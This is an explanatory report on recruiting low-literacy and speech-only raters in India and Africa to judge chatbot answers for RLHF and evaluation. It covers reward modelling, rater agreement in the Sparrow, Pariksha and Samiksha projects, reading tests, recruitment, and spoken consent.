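# Collecting trustworthy human feedback on AI from raters who read little or work through speech

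## What raters do, and why most of them read well

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Prediction alone does not make a model helpful or safe, and nobody knows how to write a program that measures either quality directly, so developers ask people to judge the model's answers for training or testing. These people, called raters, compare answers to the same question and pick the best one, or decide whether an answer is harmful. Their judgments shape how the finished model behaves towards everyone who uses it.

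Nearly all of this work involves reading, and most of the people who do it read very well. Yet about one adult in eight worldwide cannot read a simple sentence, and some developers now build speech-only AI services for them. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes one, a voice agent on trial in rural Maharashtra that enrols mothers in a health programme over the phone. Whether the callers could also judge such a system, and whether their judgments would be as trustworthy as a graduate's, depends partly on what happens to a judgment after a rater gives it.

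### From two answers to a trained model

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeepMind's 2022 dialogue model, Sparrow, is old by now, but its makers documented the human side of the work in unusual detail. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters an unfinished conversation with several possible next replies and asked them to pick the best. A preference label records such a choice. In the simplest case, it records which of two answers a rater judged better, or that the two tied. In a separate task, each rater received one rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then marked on a five-point scale whether the model had broken it. This kind of mark is a safety label, a judgment of whether an answer is harmful, offensive or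 dangerous to follow.

People cannot label every reply that a model writes during training, so the team trained two other models to evaluate Sparrow's replies. One was a reward model, which learns from preference labels to score answers, and the other estimated rule-breaking. An algorithm then adjusted Sparrow to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No human looks at individual replies at that stage, and any pattern in the labels, good or bad, reaches the finished model through the scores.

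The link between labels and scores is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training works from choices to scores. The program adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In this example, it narrows the gap between the scores each time a rater picks B and widens it a little each time a rater picks A. Sparrow's raters often chose among more than two replies, and the team used a version of the formula that handles many replies and is identical to this one when there are only two.

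Comparisons capture only the differences between answers, so two terrible answers can score as high as two excellent ones. To address this, Glaese and colleagues asked raters to flag comparisons in which every answer was poor, then pushed those answers' scores below zero.

The formula also helps to sort rater errors by how much damage they do. If careful raters choose A 88% of the time, the true difference is 2. If one label in five is instead a coin flip because the rater misheard or lost interest, A wins about 80% of the time and the fitted difference shrinks to 1.4. A still ranks higher, but it takes more labels to establish that. Shared habits do much more damage. If raters all lean towards the longer answer (length bias), collecting more labels does not help, because the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and the trained model becomes wordier. Glaese and colleagues point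 to earlier projects in which labels improved the model even though raters agreed poorly, which is reassuring about random errors but not about shared habits.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Modality means whether a rater reads the material as text or hears it as audio. It is separate from literacy, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences.

A literate rater who listens to answers through headphones can still read the instructions and the consent form, and can check a transcript when the audio is unclear. An experiment with such raters can isolate how hearing an answer affects judgment, but it doesn't show how limited literacy affects it.

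A low-literacy rater is a person who cannot easily read a short passage in their own language, however many years they spent in school. Many people with little schooling use screens. India's official health survey, the International Institute for Population Sciences' *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026), found that 58.6% of rural women aged 15 to 49 had used the internet, while only 39.7% had ten or more years of school. Even without words, a screen can help a low-literacy rater by keeping two answers in fixed places, using pictures or colours to tell them apart, and providing a button to hear either one again.

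The speech-only rater hears the material and answers by voice, keypad or picture, without reading, and may or may not be literate. On a plain phone call, the rater hears the two answers one after the other and has to remember the first while judging the second. If the rater responds aloud, software has to turn the spoken choice into a label, and it can get this wrong. When Dalmia and colleagues gave the language models in their phone agent machine transcripts of recorded speech instead of perfect ones, the share of form fields captured correctly fell by about 7 percentage points with some combinations of software and by 41 with the worst. Their form included names and phone numbers, and a choice between "one" and "two" is presumably easier to recognise, but some errors will remain.

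Raters who speak a language with no widely used written form have no customary way to read it, even if they read fluently in the language they used at school. Reading lessons would not change that, and transcription software has no agreed spelling to follow.

### How many people a text-based task leaves out

UNESCO's statisticians count people as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short and simple sentence about everyday life (Montoya, *Measuring and Monitoring Literacy at the UIS*). By that low standard, 88% of adults worldwide were literate in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports that 739 million adults and young people lack basic literacy, two-thirds of them women.

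SCOPE's *Learning*, part of an education-monitoring website, gives figures for women in individual African countries. The most recent figures for India come from the government's 2023–24 labour force survey, which the newspaper Millennium Post reports by sex and by place of residence. A minister's reply to parliament, reported in the Deccan Herald, splits the rural figure by sex.

| Population | Share who can read | Source |
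|---|---|---|
| World, age 15 and over | 88% | UN Statistics Division |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, age 15 and over | 69% | UN Statistics Division |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, women aged 25–64 | under 60% | SCOPE |
| Madagascar, women | 69% | SCOPE |
| Mali, women | under 22% | SCOPE |
| India, age 7 and over | 80.9% | Millennium Post |
| India, men | 87.2% | Millennium Post |
| India, women | 74.6% | Millennium Post |
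| India, urban | 88.9% | Millennium Post |
| India, rural | 77.5% | Millennium Post |
| India, rural men | 84.7% | Deccan Herald |
| India, rural women | 70.4% | Deccan Herald |

Schoolchildren probably raise the Indian figures, which start at age seven and so aren't directly comparable with UNESCO's figures for adults. National averages also don't show how literacy differs in the poorest households. Dalmia and colleagues cite India's 2019–21 health survey, in which more than half of the women in the poorest fifth could not read at all.

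Years of schooling are a poor substitute for a reading test. In Kenya, according to SCOPE, a quarter of people with up to four years of school can read, compared with three quarters of those with five or six years. In Benin and Nigeria, about 85% of young people who left school after five or six years could not read, while in Rwanda almost all of them could. A project that recruits "people with primary education" would therefore get many more raters who can read in Rwanda than in Benin.

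Passing UNESCO's test also does not mean that a person could do Sparrow's task. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) notes that these rates do not show whether someone can fill out a job application or follow written health instructions. According to SCOPE, about one adult in ten in France, Italy and New Zealand, and one in four in Chile, falls below the lowest level on tests of such everyday reading. Sparrow's raters had to read a conversation, several candidate replies, and web extracts of up to 500 characters offered as evidence. More than 12% of adults would surely struggle with that, though it is hard to say how many more.

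### Who has done the rating

DeepMind recruited Sparrow's raters through an online crowd-working platform and admitted only native English speakers living in the United Kingdom who held at least an undergraduate degree. In the resulting group, 66% had an undergraduate degree, 30% a master's or similar and 4% a doctorate; 81% were white. Raters practised on five to ten tasks that the researchers had written, with explanations of the right answers. The team then kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. These checks are control items, which have a known right answer and test attention or understanding.

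More recent projects look similar. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward model quality, used three "well-educated postgraduates", who were expected to take 20 seconds per judgment on average, a pace that assumes fluent reading. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, used three human experts per item. A small group of PhD students labelled the data for *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several kinds of media. None of these four projects seems likely to have included a rater who reads with difficulty, though four is a small sample and large commercial efforts may recruit more widely.

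Most raters read well because the material and instructions are text, and researchers who want clean data have every incentive to recruit people who will follow long written guidelines. *Omni-Reward* offers a more principled defence. Its raters judged answers against a criterion written out for each item, and it argues that this leaves less room for cultural or individual interpretation, so a lack of diversity among raters matters less. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a criterion like "which answer is shorter". It is much less persuasive when the question is which of two pieces of advice a person would rather receive, because the rater's own situation is then part of what the label should record.

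### What "trustworthy" means

A set of labels can be trustworthy in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to separate four tests.

Consistency means that a rater gives the same judgment when an item is repeated, and that different raters agree with each other. Researchers call agreement between raters inter-rater reliability and often report it as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Sparrow's graduate raters, who had been screened and given practice, agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44. The PhD students who rated for *Omni-Reward* reached 0.701. Agreement among low-literacy raters should be compared with figures like these rather than with perfect agreement.

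Consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on language models, used labels bought from the company Scale AI. The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate the trained model with the same pool of raters, since a good result would show only that the model had learned to satisfy them, quirks included. In the Sparrow study, many of the people who chose the best reply had never done the rule-breaking task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that some of them unknowingly picked replies that broke a rule. Their labels may have recorded their preferences accurately but were weak evidence about safety. With raters who listen to replies, the equivalent worry is that a label reflects the voice or whichever answer came last.

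Representation is the extent to which the people a model affects are among those who judge it. It can conflict with consistency. *Omni-Reward* discarded 15% of its samples because the raters could not agree on the better output, which is ordinary quality control and leaves a cleaner dataset. But with a more varied group of raters, some of the discarded samples might be ones where people from different backgrounds want different things.

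The last test is whether the rater gives the judgment freely. Sparrow's raters gave informed consent, DeepMind's policy required at least a local living wage, and raters could skip a distressing task without penalty. These protections work only if the rater understands and believes them. A written consent form does little for someone who cannot read it, and a rater who thinks the wrong answer will cost them the payment is not really giving their own opinion.

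### The study that would answer the question

The most direct evidence would come from training a reward model on labels from low-literacy raters and reporting their reliability. A good study would give the same pairs of answers, in the same language, to three groups: low-literacy raters who listen, fluent readers who listen, and fluent readers who read. The second group is needed to separate the effect of literacy from the effect of listening. The researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's labels and test how well each model predicts new judgments from all three groups. If the model trained on low-literacy raters' labels predicted those raters' new choices better than the model trained on readers' labels did, the low-literacy raters' labels would contain information that the readers' labels lack. If it could not predict those raters' new choices, their labels would be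 mostly noise.

A brief search found no such study, which is only weak evidence that none exists. The closest one it found is only loosely related. In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) put ten survey questions to 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, using six formats. "Low-literacy" here meant having no undergraduate degree, and 18% of the women had secondary schooling. DeepMind required Sparrow's raters to have an undergraduate degree, so none of these women would have qualified, including those who read well.

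Women who received a web form answered 51% of the questions on average, compared with 74% for those who heard an automated voice on the phone and 89% for those who heard a version with local dialect, respectful forms of address and small sounds that signal attention. Some of the gap may come from the 21 local volunteers who ran the study, because each handled a single format and Maurya did not assign the formats at random. The study also measured only completion. Nobody checked whether a woman would give the same answer twice or asked her to compare two answers from a model.

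The lowest figure, 46%, came from the paper interview, in which a volunteer read every question aloud and wrote down the replies, so those women did not need to read anything either. The later questions dealt with menstruation and contraception, and some women probably preferred not to discuss these topics in person with a local volunteer.

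## Finding raters in India and Africa

Researchers who want to compare low-literacy raters with fluent readers can start with organisations that already pay people outside the big cities for data work. Two of the largest rating projects of this kind ran through Karya, an Indian non-profit whose smartphone app gives low-income people paid tasks in their own languages. Together, these projects collected about 240,000 human judgments of chatbot answers. Most of Karya's workers probably read well, even though researchers tend to describe them as rural or marginalised.

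### Pariksha: 90,000 judgments from people reading on phones

In 2024, researchers from Microsoft and Karya tested 30 language models in ten Indian languages (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024, *PARIKSHA*). They believed it was the first such evaluation to include rural and marginalised communities. The models are long out of date, but the project is still useful for learning about the raters.

Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language: five on health, five on money and ten on local culture. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. For each item, a Karya worker read the question and two answers on a phone, picked the better answer or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. The app hid the models' names. In a separate task, workers scored single answers for language, quality and made-up facts. Three people judged every item, making about 90,000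 judgments in total. Karya's *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* reports that the work took less than three weeks. Watts and colleagues report five minutes per item, which comes to about 7,600 hours of rating, so it is possible to find and train enough people quickly.

The table shows their agreement with one another as Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It also shows their agreement with an LLM judge, a language model (here GPT-4) that rates answers in place of a human.

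| Questions | People with each other, pairs | People with GPT-4, pairs | People with each other, single answers | People with GPT-4, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Local culture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and money | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Sparrow's graduate raters scored 0.44 on a related measure when they chose the best of three replies, so the Karya workers' 0.54 looks good for a group with little experience of chatbot answers. The comparison probably makes the Karya workers look a little better than they are, because some of Pariksha's models wrote gibberish in Indian languages, and raters can easily agree that a gibberish reply is worse.

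Raters agreed less on answers about culture than on answers about health and money. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, but customs differ between districts and families, so two raters who disagree about how well an answer describes a custom may both be right.

The team repeated a tenth of the pairs with the two answers swapped to see whether their order mattered. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, which is good evidence that the workers were paying attention. It is much weaker evidence that people listening by phone would be as consistent, because they can't glance back at the first answer.

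The workers were also misled by made-up facts less often than GPT-4. When both answers contained made-up facts, the workers picked a winner 53% of the time and otherwise called a tie, while GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time.

These workers could almost certainly read, although Watts and colleagues did not test them. The app recorded speech only for the workers' reasons, and everything else was text. In an earlier technical report, Watts and colleagues explain that they cut answers to 300 words because people would be judging them on smartphones. Someone who reads haltingly, at 60 words a minute, would need ten minutes to read two answers of that length, twice the reported average for a whole item. Many answers were presumably shorter, but workers also had to search the web to check for made-up facts, which takes more reading.

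The team recorded nothing about the workers except their native language. Watts and colleagues nonetheless write in the technical report that the workers "represent the average Indian". Nobody can check this without knowing the workers' age, sex, schooling or income.

Even so, Karya's workers are probably a broader group than the usual raters for Indian languages. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of whether models answer safely in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual people fluent in English checked 3,000 answers. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of conversations in Indian languages, relied on two or three graduate students per conversation.

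### Samiksha: local organisations choose the topics

Pariksha's questions came from researchers and Karya staff or workers. Its successor, Samiksha, started with organisations that deal with the public. Microsoft and Karya ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tries to give ordinary people a say in how AI is tested and governed.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam that ran from June to August 2025. The team first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already had a chatbot, about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Karya workers then wrote 810 questions based on those topics. One writer, who had diabetes and disliked taking tablets, wanted to know how to manage without them. Finally, workers rated three models' answers,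 marking each "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and leaving a voice note to explain each mark. They also compared answers in pairs and explained those choices aloud.

Unlike Pariksha, the pilot study describes its fifteen workers. They were aged 19 to 36, and eleven were women. Fourteen had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. Hamna and colleagues reasonably present them as typical chatbot users, but they poorly represent people who have never used a chatbot or cannot read a chatbot's replies.

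This description covers the 15 people who wrote the questions, but only 12 of them were among the 23 people who rated the answers. The schooling of the other 11 raters is unknown. Some of them may have had less education than the writers, though they too had to read long answers about health.

The full project covered health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report about 150,000 human judgments but do not describe the raters' schooling. Workers in the pilot had found it difficult and slow to record a spoken explanation for every mark, so the full project kept only one, about whether the answer suited local circumstances. If young people with degrees struggled to record four voice notes per answer, a speech-only rater on a phone call should probably not have to explain every choice.

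### Why people and LLM judges agreed in one project and not the other

In the Samiksha pilot, the correlation between human scores and LLM judges' scores was only about 0.13. In Pariksha, the kappa between people and GPT-4 was 0.49 for pairwise comparisons. Most of this gap may have nothing to do with the raters, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the Samiksha raters were guessing.

The two numbers are different statistics from different tasks. The 0.49 is a kappa, which measures how often two judges put an item in the same category, with an allowance for chance. It comes from comparing pairs of answers. The pilot's 0.13 is a Pearson correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it comes from scoring answers one at a time. Pariksha's kappa for single answers was 0.31, which is a fairer comparison with the pilot's figure.

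The choice of models probably matters most. Pariksha's ranged from GPT-4o to small models that could barely write the language, while the pilot used three strong ones. Suppose that a person's score is the true quality of an answer plus some error, and that an LLM judge's score is the same quality plus an unrelated error of the same size. If V is the variance of true quality across the answers and E is the variance of each error, then:

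correlation = V / (V + E)

When V equals E, the correlation is 0.5. If the researchers drop the weak models and V shrinks to 15% of E, the correlation falls to 0.13, even though both judges are as careful as before. The real data are messier but fit the pattern. The pilot's LLM judges gave almost everything close to the top score, which left little variation for human scores to match.

Pariksha also combined three people's ratings, which cancels out some individual errors, before comparing them with GPT-4's. It is unclear whether the pilot did the same.

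Hamna and colleagues instead argue that the correlation is low because LLM judges are lenient and overlook missing information, subtle factual errors and clumsy language that native speakers notice. This is plausible, and Pariksha's results on made-up facts support it. But careless human scores would also produce a low correlation. Distinguishing the two explanations requires having several people rate the same answers and checking whether they agree with each other, but the pilot's analysis compared people only with LLM judges.

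The full project gives a little evidence that raters agree. Two people judged many of the same items, and the same three models topped the leaderboards built from each set of human ratings, with moderate disagreement further down. But Bhat and colleagues report no kappa, and a leaderboard averages so many judgments that random errors mostly cancel, so two people could disagree about a large share of individual answers and still produce the same top three.

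Human and LLM rankings of models matched less closely in the full Samiksha project than in Pariksha. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.27 in Samiksha, compared with 0.76 for pairs of answers and 0.65 for single answers in Pariksha. The models in Samiksha were again close together. The human averages for the best and worst of the 14 models were only 0.25 apart on a scale from 1 to 3, so a small change in scores could move a model several places.

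Bhat and colleagues emphasize what they call the "GPT-5 paradox", in which LLM judges ranked GPT-5 first while people who scored single answers ranked it last. But GPT-5 came second when people compared pairs of answers, so the paradox seems to result at least as much from the form of the task as from any difference between people and LLM judges.

The project also brought in experts. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that specialists reviewed a representative sample of the workers' ratings and that their judgments matched the workers'. Bhat and colleagues describe workshops in which 11 experts rated a small set of answers, but they give no figure for how often the experts agreed with the workers. The workshops were more useful for showing what the workers might miss. A young graduate might not notice, as the finance specialists did, that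 many answers assumed access to a formal bank, when most people in the communities those specialists serve borrow informally.

### Who works for Karya

By July 2026, Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and was active in every Indian state. It had just over 50,000 workers at the start of 2025, according to its *End of The Year 2025* (2025), so it can recruit quickly.

The average worker is a woman in her early twenties who stayed at school until Class 11 or 12 and usually has no formal job. Nearly a third of workers belong to at least one government welfare scheme, and 72% had no income of their own before joining. Many of these workers can fairly be called marginalised, but not low-literacy. By contrast, most rural women aged 15 to 49 in India's official health survey had less than ten years of school. That survey includes older women, who had fewer chances to study, so the gap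 between these workers and rural women in their twenties is probably smaller.

"Rural" and "marginalised" describe where people live and how much money or power they have, not whether they can read. A project that recruits on either basis needs to check how well its raters read before describing its results as evidence about low-literacy raters.

Workers vary widely around the average, so a workforce of 200,000 could include thousands of people who read with difficulty, but they are unlikely to reach a rating task. According to the organisation's entry for a prize competition, MIT Solve's *Karya*, workers start with jobs such as recording speech, translating or labelling images, and can move up to evaluating AI after training. Each step probably favours people who read better. Samiksha's question-writers also had to compose text, which may help explain why nearly all of them had been to university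 or college.

One Karya project may have come closer to the people whom text-based rating leaves out. Sanmati, which finished collecting data in 2025, involved 20,000 low-income women in eight states and six languages. They completed tasks about gender bias in Indian-language sentences. Karya describes them as evaluators as well as designers, so the project collected judgments from a group that AI developers seldom consult. Karya gives no reading levels or agreement figures for the women, and they may well have had to read the sentences. In the 2025 report, a student in Kerala recalls explaining Karya's projects to her mother, who later worked on Sanmati. Families may be a good way to reach older women, provided that the women do the rating themselves.

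Commercial developers have begun to use the same workforce. When Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, it announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of how well models handle agriculture and law in Indian languages. Experts from Indian non-profits are helping, and Anthropic intends to publish the tests. By July, according to Karya, its workers and these experts were judging answers from Anthropic's model Claude in seven languages. Neither organisation's announcement includes the number of raters, their schooling or how well they agreed. Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* describes the Anthropic partnership and also cites 90,000 evaluations covering 30 models and ten languages in three weeks, but those figures are from the earlier Pariksha project, not the work with Anthropic.

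### Recording speech and judging recordings

Karya has worked with far more people on speech than on rating. Project Vaani, which ended in 2025, collected Indian dialects from nearly 48,000 people in 33 districts. Collections like this show that many people will talk into a phone for pay, but not whether they can judge an answer or whether they can read.

In one common kind of recording work, the app displays a sentence and the worker reads it aloud. Karya describes a project in which staff checked a million written sentences and sent them to rural workers, who recorded thousands of hours of speech. In *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, Bali, a Microsoft researcher, also mentions the material that workers are "reading into their smartphones". A big speech collection can therefore come entirely from people who can read. But two people can record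 a conversation about farming or the price of onions without reading anything. Microsoft also paid for such recordings, partly because the need to read and type keeps many Indians from using automated services.

After someone records a clip, a second person validates it by listening and deciding whether it is good enough to keep. Some of Karya's workers do this for a living. One validator in Arunachal Pradesh, in India's far north-east, travelled from village to village to teach people to use the app and then checked their recordings.

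Validating clips looks like a good starting point for speech-only raters, provided the checks don't require reading. Raters can judge whether the speaker is audible, whether the clip is in the right language, or whether the speaker is describing the picture on the screen without reading, but they would have to read to confirm that a clip matches a written sentence. The checks that don't require reading usually have right answers, so a team can plant some bad clips as control items and see who catches them before it asks anyone for an opinion.

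Good validators will not necessarily make good raters. A validator hears a one-sentence clip that lasts a few seconds, while a rater comparing two 300-word answers has to listen for four minutes at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute. Raters also have to judge which advice would be useful, which validators don't. Validation can show that a person hears well, understands instructions and concentrates, but a project would still have to test whether they can compare long answers and judge advice.

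### What is known from Africa

There is much less evidence on African raters. Karya's software is used in Kenya through the agricultural non-profit Digital Green, and in Ethiopia through a partner called Leyu. Karya has translated its app and arranged for data to stay within a region where the law requires it. The local partners design the tasks, sign up workers, and manage quality and payment. This infrastructure is useful, but Karya does not report how many of these workers judge model answers, or whether they can read. The Collective Intelligence Project says Uganda has expressed interest in running its own version of Samiksha.

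In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people judged the answers of six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They agreed about as well in Yoruba and Pidgin as in English on whether an answer was harmful. Depending on the model, their kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 in Yoruba, from 0.75 to 0.96 in Pidgin and from 0.70 to 0.98 in English. This is encouraging about the languages, but two people who work closely together may come to share habits, so their high agreement doesn't show how well two strangers from different towns, or raters with low literacy, would agree.

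Other African data projects could help with recruiting, including three speech collections (African Next Voices, WAXAL and the Kinyarwanda part of Mozilla's Common Voice) and Google's Amplify Initiative, which gathers other kinds of local data. A team recruiting through one of them should ask whether contributors read from a script or spoke freely, who checked the recordings, and whether two listeners ever checked the same clip. The answers would show whether the project has contacts among people who cannot read and whether it has experience measuring judgments made by ear.

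### Testing whether someone can read

A project has to test reading directly, because neither a village address nor a low income identifies low-literacy raters. Schooling is also a poor guide, as the contrast between Benin and Rwanda showed. Asking "can you read?" is risky because some people will be embarrassed and others will say yes if they can sign their name.

Household surveys have long used a better method, in which the interviewer asks the person to read a short, simple sentence aloud from a card and notes whether they read all of it, part of it or none. The test takes less than a minute and needs no equipment. The team should prepare several cards, so that people waiting nearby cannot learn the sentence by listening, and record separately when someone fails because of poor eyesight.

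One sentence will identify people who cannot read at all, but not those who can manage a sentence and would struggle with a chatbot's answer. They count as low-literacy raters too. A second card could have a passage of 50 or 60 words in the style of a model's answer, followed by two spoken questions about its meaning, because some people can sound out words without understanding them. Both cards should be in the language the person will be rating. If the person went to school in another language, the team should test that one as well. This would distinguish a Bhili speaker who reads Hindi fluently but has never read Bhili from one who reads nothing.

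If only people who fail the card get the job, some good readers will pretend to read badly. Hiring readers and non-readers on the same terms removes that incentive, and a proper comparison needs both groups. Testing everyone, including people with degrees, makes the card less humiliating for those who cannot read it.

Estimating how many people to test helps a team plan its recruiting. About 70% of rural Indian women can read, so a team that wants 60 who cannot should expect to test about 200, if the women it meets are typical. The share who cannot read is probably much smaller among workers already on a platform like Karya's. If it were 5%, the team would have to test about 1,200. Recruiting in villages may well be cheaper than searching an existing workforce.

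### Reaching people through groups, homes and shared phones

Local organisations can introduce a project to people who would ignore a stranger's message, but they have little time to spare. The five organisations in the Samiksha pilot were willing to help and could manage a few hour-long sessions without pay. Finding 200 people and testing their reading is much more to ask, so a project should budget for it. Hamna and colleagues plan to start paying such organisations as their role grows.

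The choice of organisation can also change the judgments. Organisations in the pilot reported that community health workers preferred short answers, while patients and carers liked longer and more reassuring ones. A team that recruits through a health programme and ends up with its staff would therefore learn the staff's preference instead of the patients' and carers'. Organisations may also put forward their most confident members, especially if they want to make a good impression. It is better to ask for a full list of members and choose from it at random, and to use more than one organisation. The invitation should be in everyday language. The Collective Intelligence Project found that terms like "evals" and "judges" could feel distant to its local partners, and that concrete examples worked far better.

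Women are harder to reach because many rarely leave home. Karya cites Indian survey data in which more than half of rural women in non-farm work do it at home, and another 18% travel no more than 1.5 kilometres for it. Husbands and in-laws often decide whether a woman can work at all. A rating session at the district office will miss most of these women, even if it pays well. Karya also reports a trial with 1,670 households in West Bengal in which women were three times as likely to take up jobs when the work was flexible and home-based. Short sessions that women can pause and resume at home would probably recruit more of them than a larger advertising budget would.

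Raters who work at home may not have their own phone. Karya says in its competition entry that 80% of rural Indians have access to a smartphone, but access may mean borrowing a husband's phone in the evening. If the software identifies people by phone number, a couple may appear as one rater, or one person may answer under two names. The team should register people separately from phones, ask who owns the phone and when it is free, and lend one where necessary. Cheap phones also cause problems. One of Karya's student workers found that tasks ran more smoothly after he replaced a phone that had 2 gigabytes of memory.

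Families can also influence the answers. A pharmacist who works for Karya says that she and her husband often do their tasks together in the evenings. If a couple discuss the same item before answering, they will agree more often than two people answering independently. One remedy is to never give the same item to two people in one household. Privacy also matters, particularly for health questions, and a lack of it may explain why Maurya's in-person interviews did so badly. Someone the rater knows may therefore be the best person to recruit her, but may not be the right person to sit with her while she works.

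### Keeping a record of who was missed

Even when a team recruits carefully, some people will refuse, lack a phone, fail the practice round or drop out. Few projects report these losses. Pariksha and Samiksha, for example, give detailed counts of judgments but not the number of people who tried the work and gave up.

A simple log of everyone the team approaches would be enough. It should note each person's sex, rough age, language and reading result, how far they got, and why they stopped. People who refuse the reading card need their own category, because guessing whether they can read would defeat the purpose of the test.

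Suppose a team invites 100 readers and 100 non-readers, and 80 readers and 30 non-readers finish. If the team reports only that it had 110 raters, nobody will notice that non-readers fell from half of the group to about a quarter. Giving each non-reader's judgments more weight can restore the balance between the two groups, but the 30 non-readers who stayed may not represent the 70 who left. They may have their own phones, better hearing or more free time, and they may prefer different answers. A short call asking a few of those who left to judge two or three of the same pairs would give some idea of how much their absence matters.

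## Obtaining consent and setting pay

After finding raters, a team has to explain the work, get their agreement and decide what to pay them. Mistakes at this stage can be unfair to raters and make their labels less reliable. For example, a rater who believes she has promised to finish may stop listening halfway through and press any button.

### What a rater has to understand

The purpose of the work is hard to picture for someone who has never used a chatbot, but a short explanation can cover what matters. A staff member might say: "A company is making a computer program that answers people's questions. You will hear two of its answers and tell us which is better. The company will change the program so that it gives more answers like the ones people choose." This leaves out reward models, which are unlikely to affect anyone's decision to take part. The staff member should probably add that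 the company hopes to make money from the program, because some people would object to that or want more pay.

Voice recordings need their own explanation. Workers in both Pariksha and Samiksha recorded spoken reasons for their choices. These recordings can reveal more about a person than the choices do, because a neighbour could recognise the voice and the speaker may mention an illness or a debt. Raters should know who will hear the recording, which companies will store it and whether anyone will use it to train speech software. A team can ask for permission to record separately from consent to take part, and let people who refuse recording answer by keypad.

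Withdrawal is the hardest part to explain honestly. Before training, the team can delete a rater's labels. After training, those labels have slightly changed the reward model, which in turn has changed the chatbot. The company can still delete its copy of the labels, but their effect remains unless it retrains the models, which it is unlikely to do for one person. Publication is even harder to undo. Karya plans to release the dialect recordings from Project Vaani openly, and nobody can recall files that other people have already downloaded. An honest promise therefore includes a deadline: "Until the end of March, you can ask us to delete your answers. After that, the program will have learned from them, and we can't undo that."

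A person who refuses paid work loses the wage, so it isn't quite true that she loses nothing by refusing, as consent scripts usually say. She needs to be able to trust that she won't lose anything else, such as her place in a savings group or the goodwill of the health worker who introduced the project. Paying everyone for the consent session, whatever they decide, makes this easier to believe.

### Asking without a form

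The simplest substitute for a form is a spoken explanation in the rater's own dialect. *Evaluation of two communication tools, slideshow and theater, to improve participants' understanding* (Palmeirim, Mohammed and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study on Pemba Island, Tanzania, in which a spoken session worked significantly better than a consent form alone. Staff should follow a fixed script or play a recording so that every rater hears the same information about withdrawal and pay.

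The staff member then asks the person to explain the main points back, using questions such as "If your sister wanted to know what happens to your voice after today, what would you tell her?" "Do you understand?" is a poor question because most people will politely say yes. If the answer is wrong, the staff member explains the point differently and asks again. Someone who still thinks she can't stop should not start work that day. The team should also record which points people get wrong, because if half of them make the same mistake, the script is at fault.

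A witness protects raters who cannot check what the consent document says. The witness should be able to read the document, hear the whole explanation and have no stake in the outcome. This rules out the recruiter and probably a rater's husband. If consent is given by phone, the witness can join the call.

The team can record the person agreeing aloud instead of asking for a signature. The recording should include her explanation of the main points, because a "yes" alone doesn't show that she understood them. This creates another voice recording that could identify her, so the team should store it apart from her ratings and limit who can open it.

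### Two consent studies in the Gambia

Some of the best evidence on consent without reading comes from medical research in the Gambia, where the main languages have no standard written form. *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* (Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues, 2014) describes turning an eleven-part information sheet for a planned malaria trial into a film of about 20 minutes. Members of the trial team acted out the scenes, animations showed side effects, and translators recorded narration in Mandinka, Fula and Wolof, which other native speakers checked against the English text. Reviewers of the first draft still found that it left out nausea and that one narrator had said "lower abdominal pain" instead of "abdominal pain".

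The team showed the film to 42 healthy volunteers, fewer than a tenth of whom had any Western education, and then asked them questions aloud. The average scores imply that 40 of the 42 knew that taking part was voluntary, but that nobody correctly answered one of the two questions about randomisation (assigning treatments by chance). The volunteers could picture a headache or a blood test, but they had probably never come across randomisation. Many raters are likely to find "training an AI model" similarly unfamiliar, so teams should test that part of the script most carefully.

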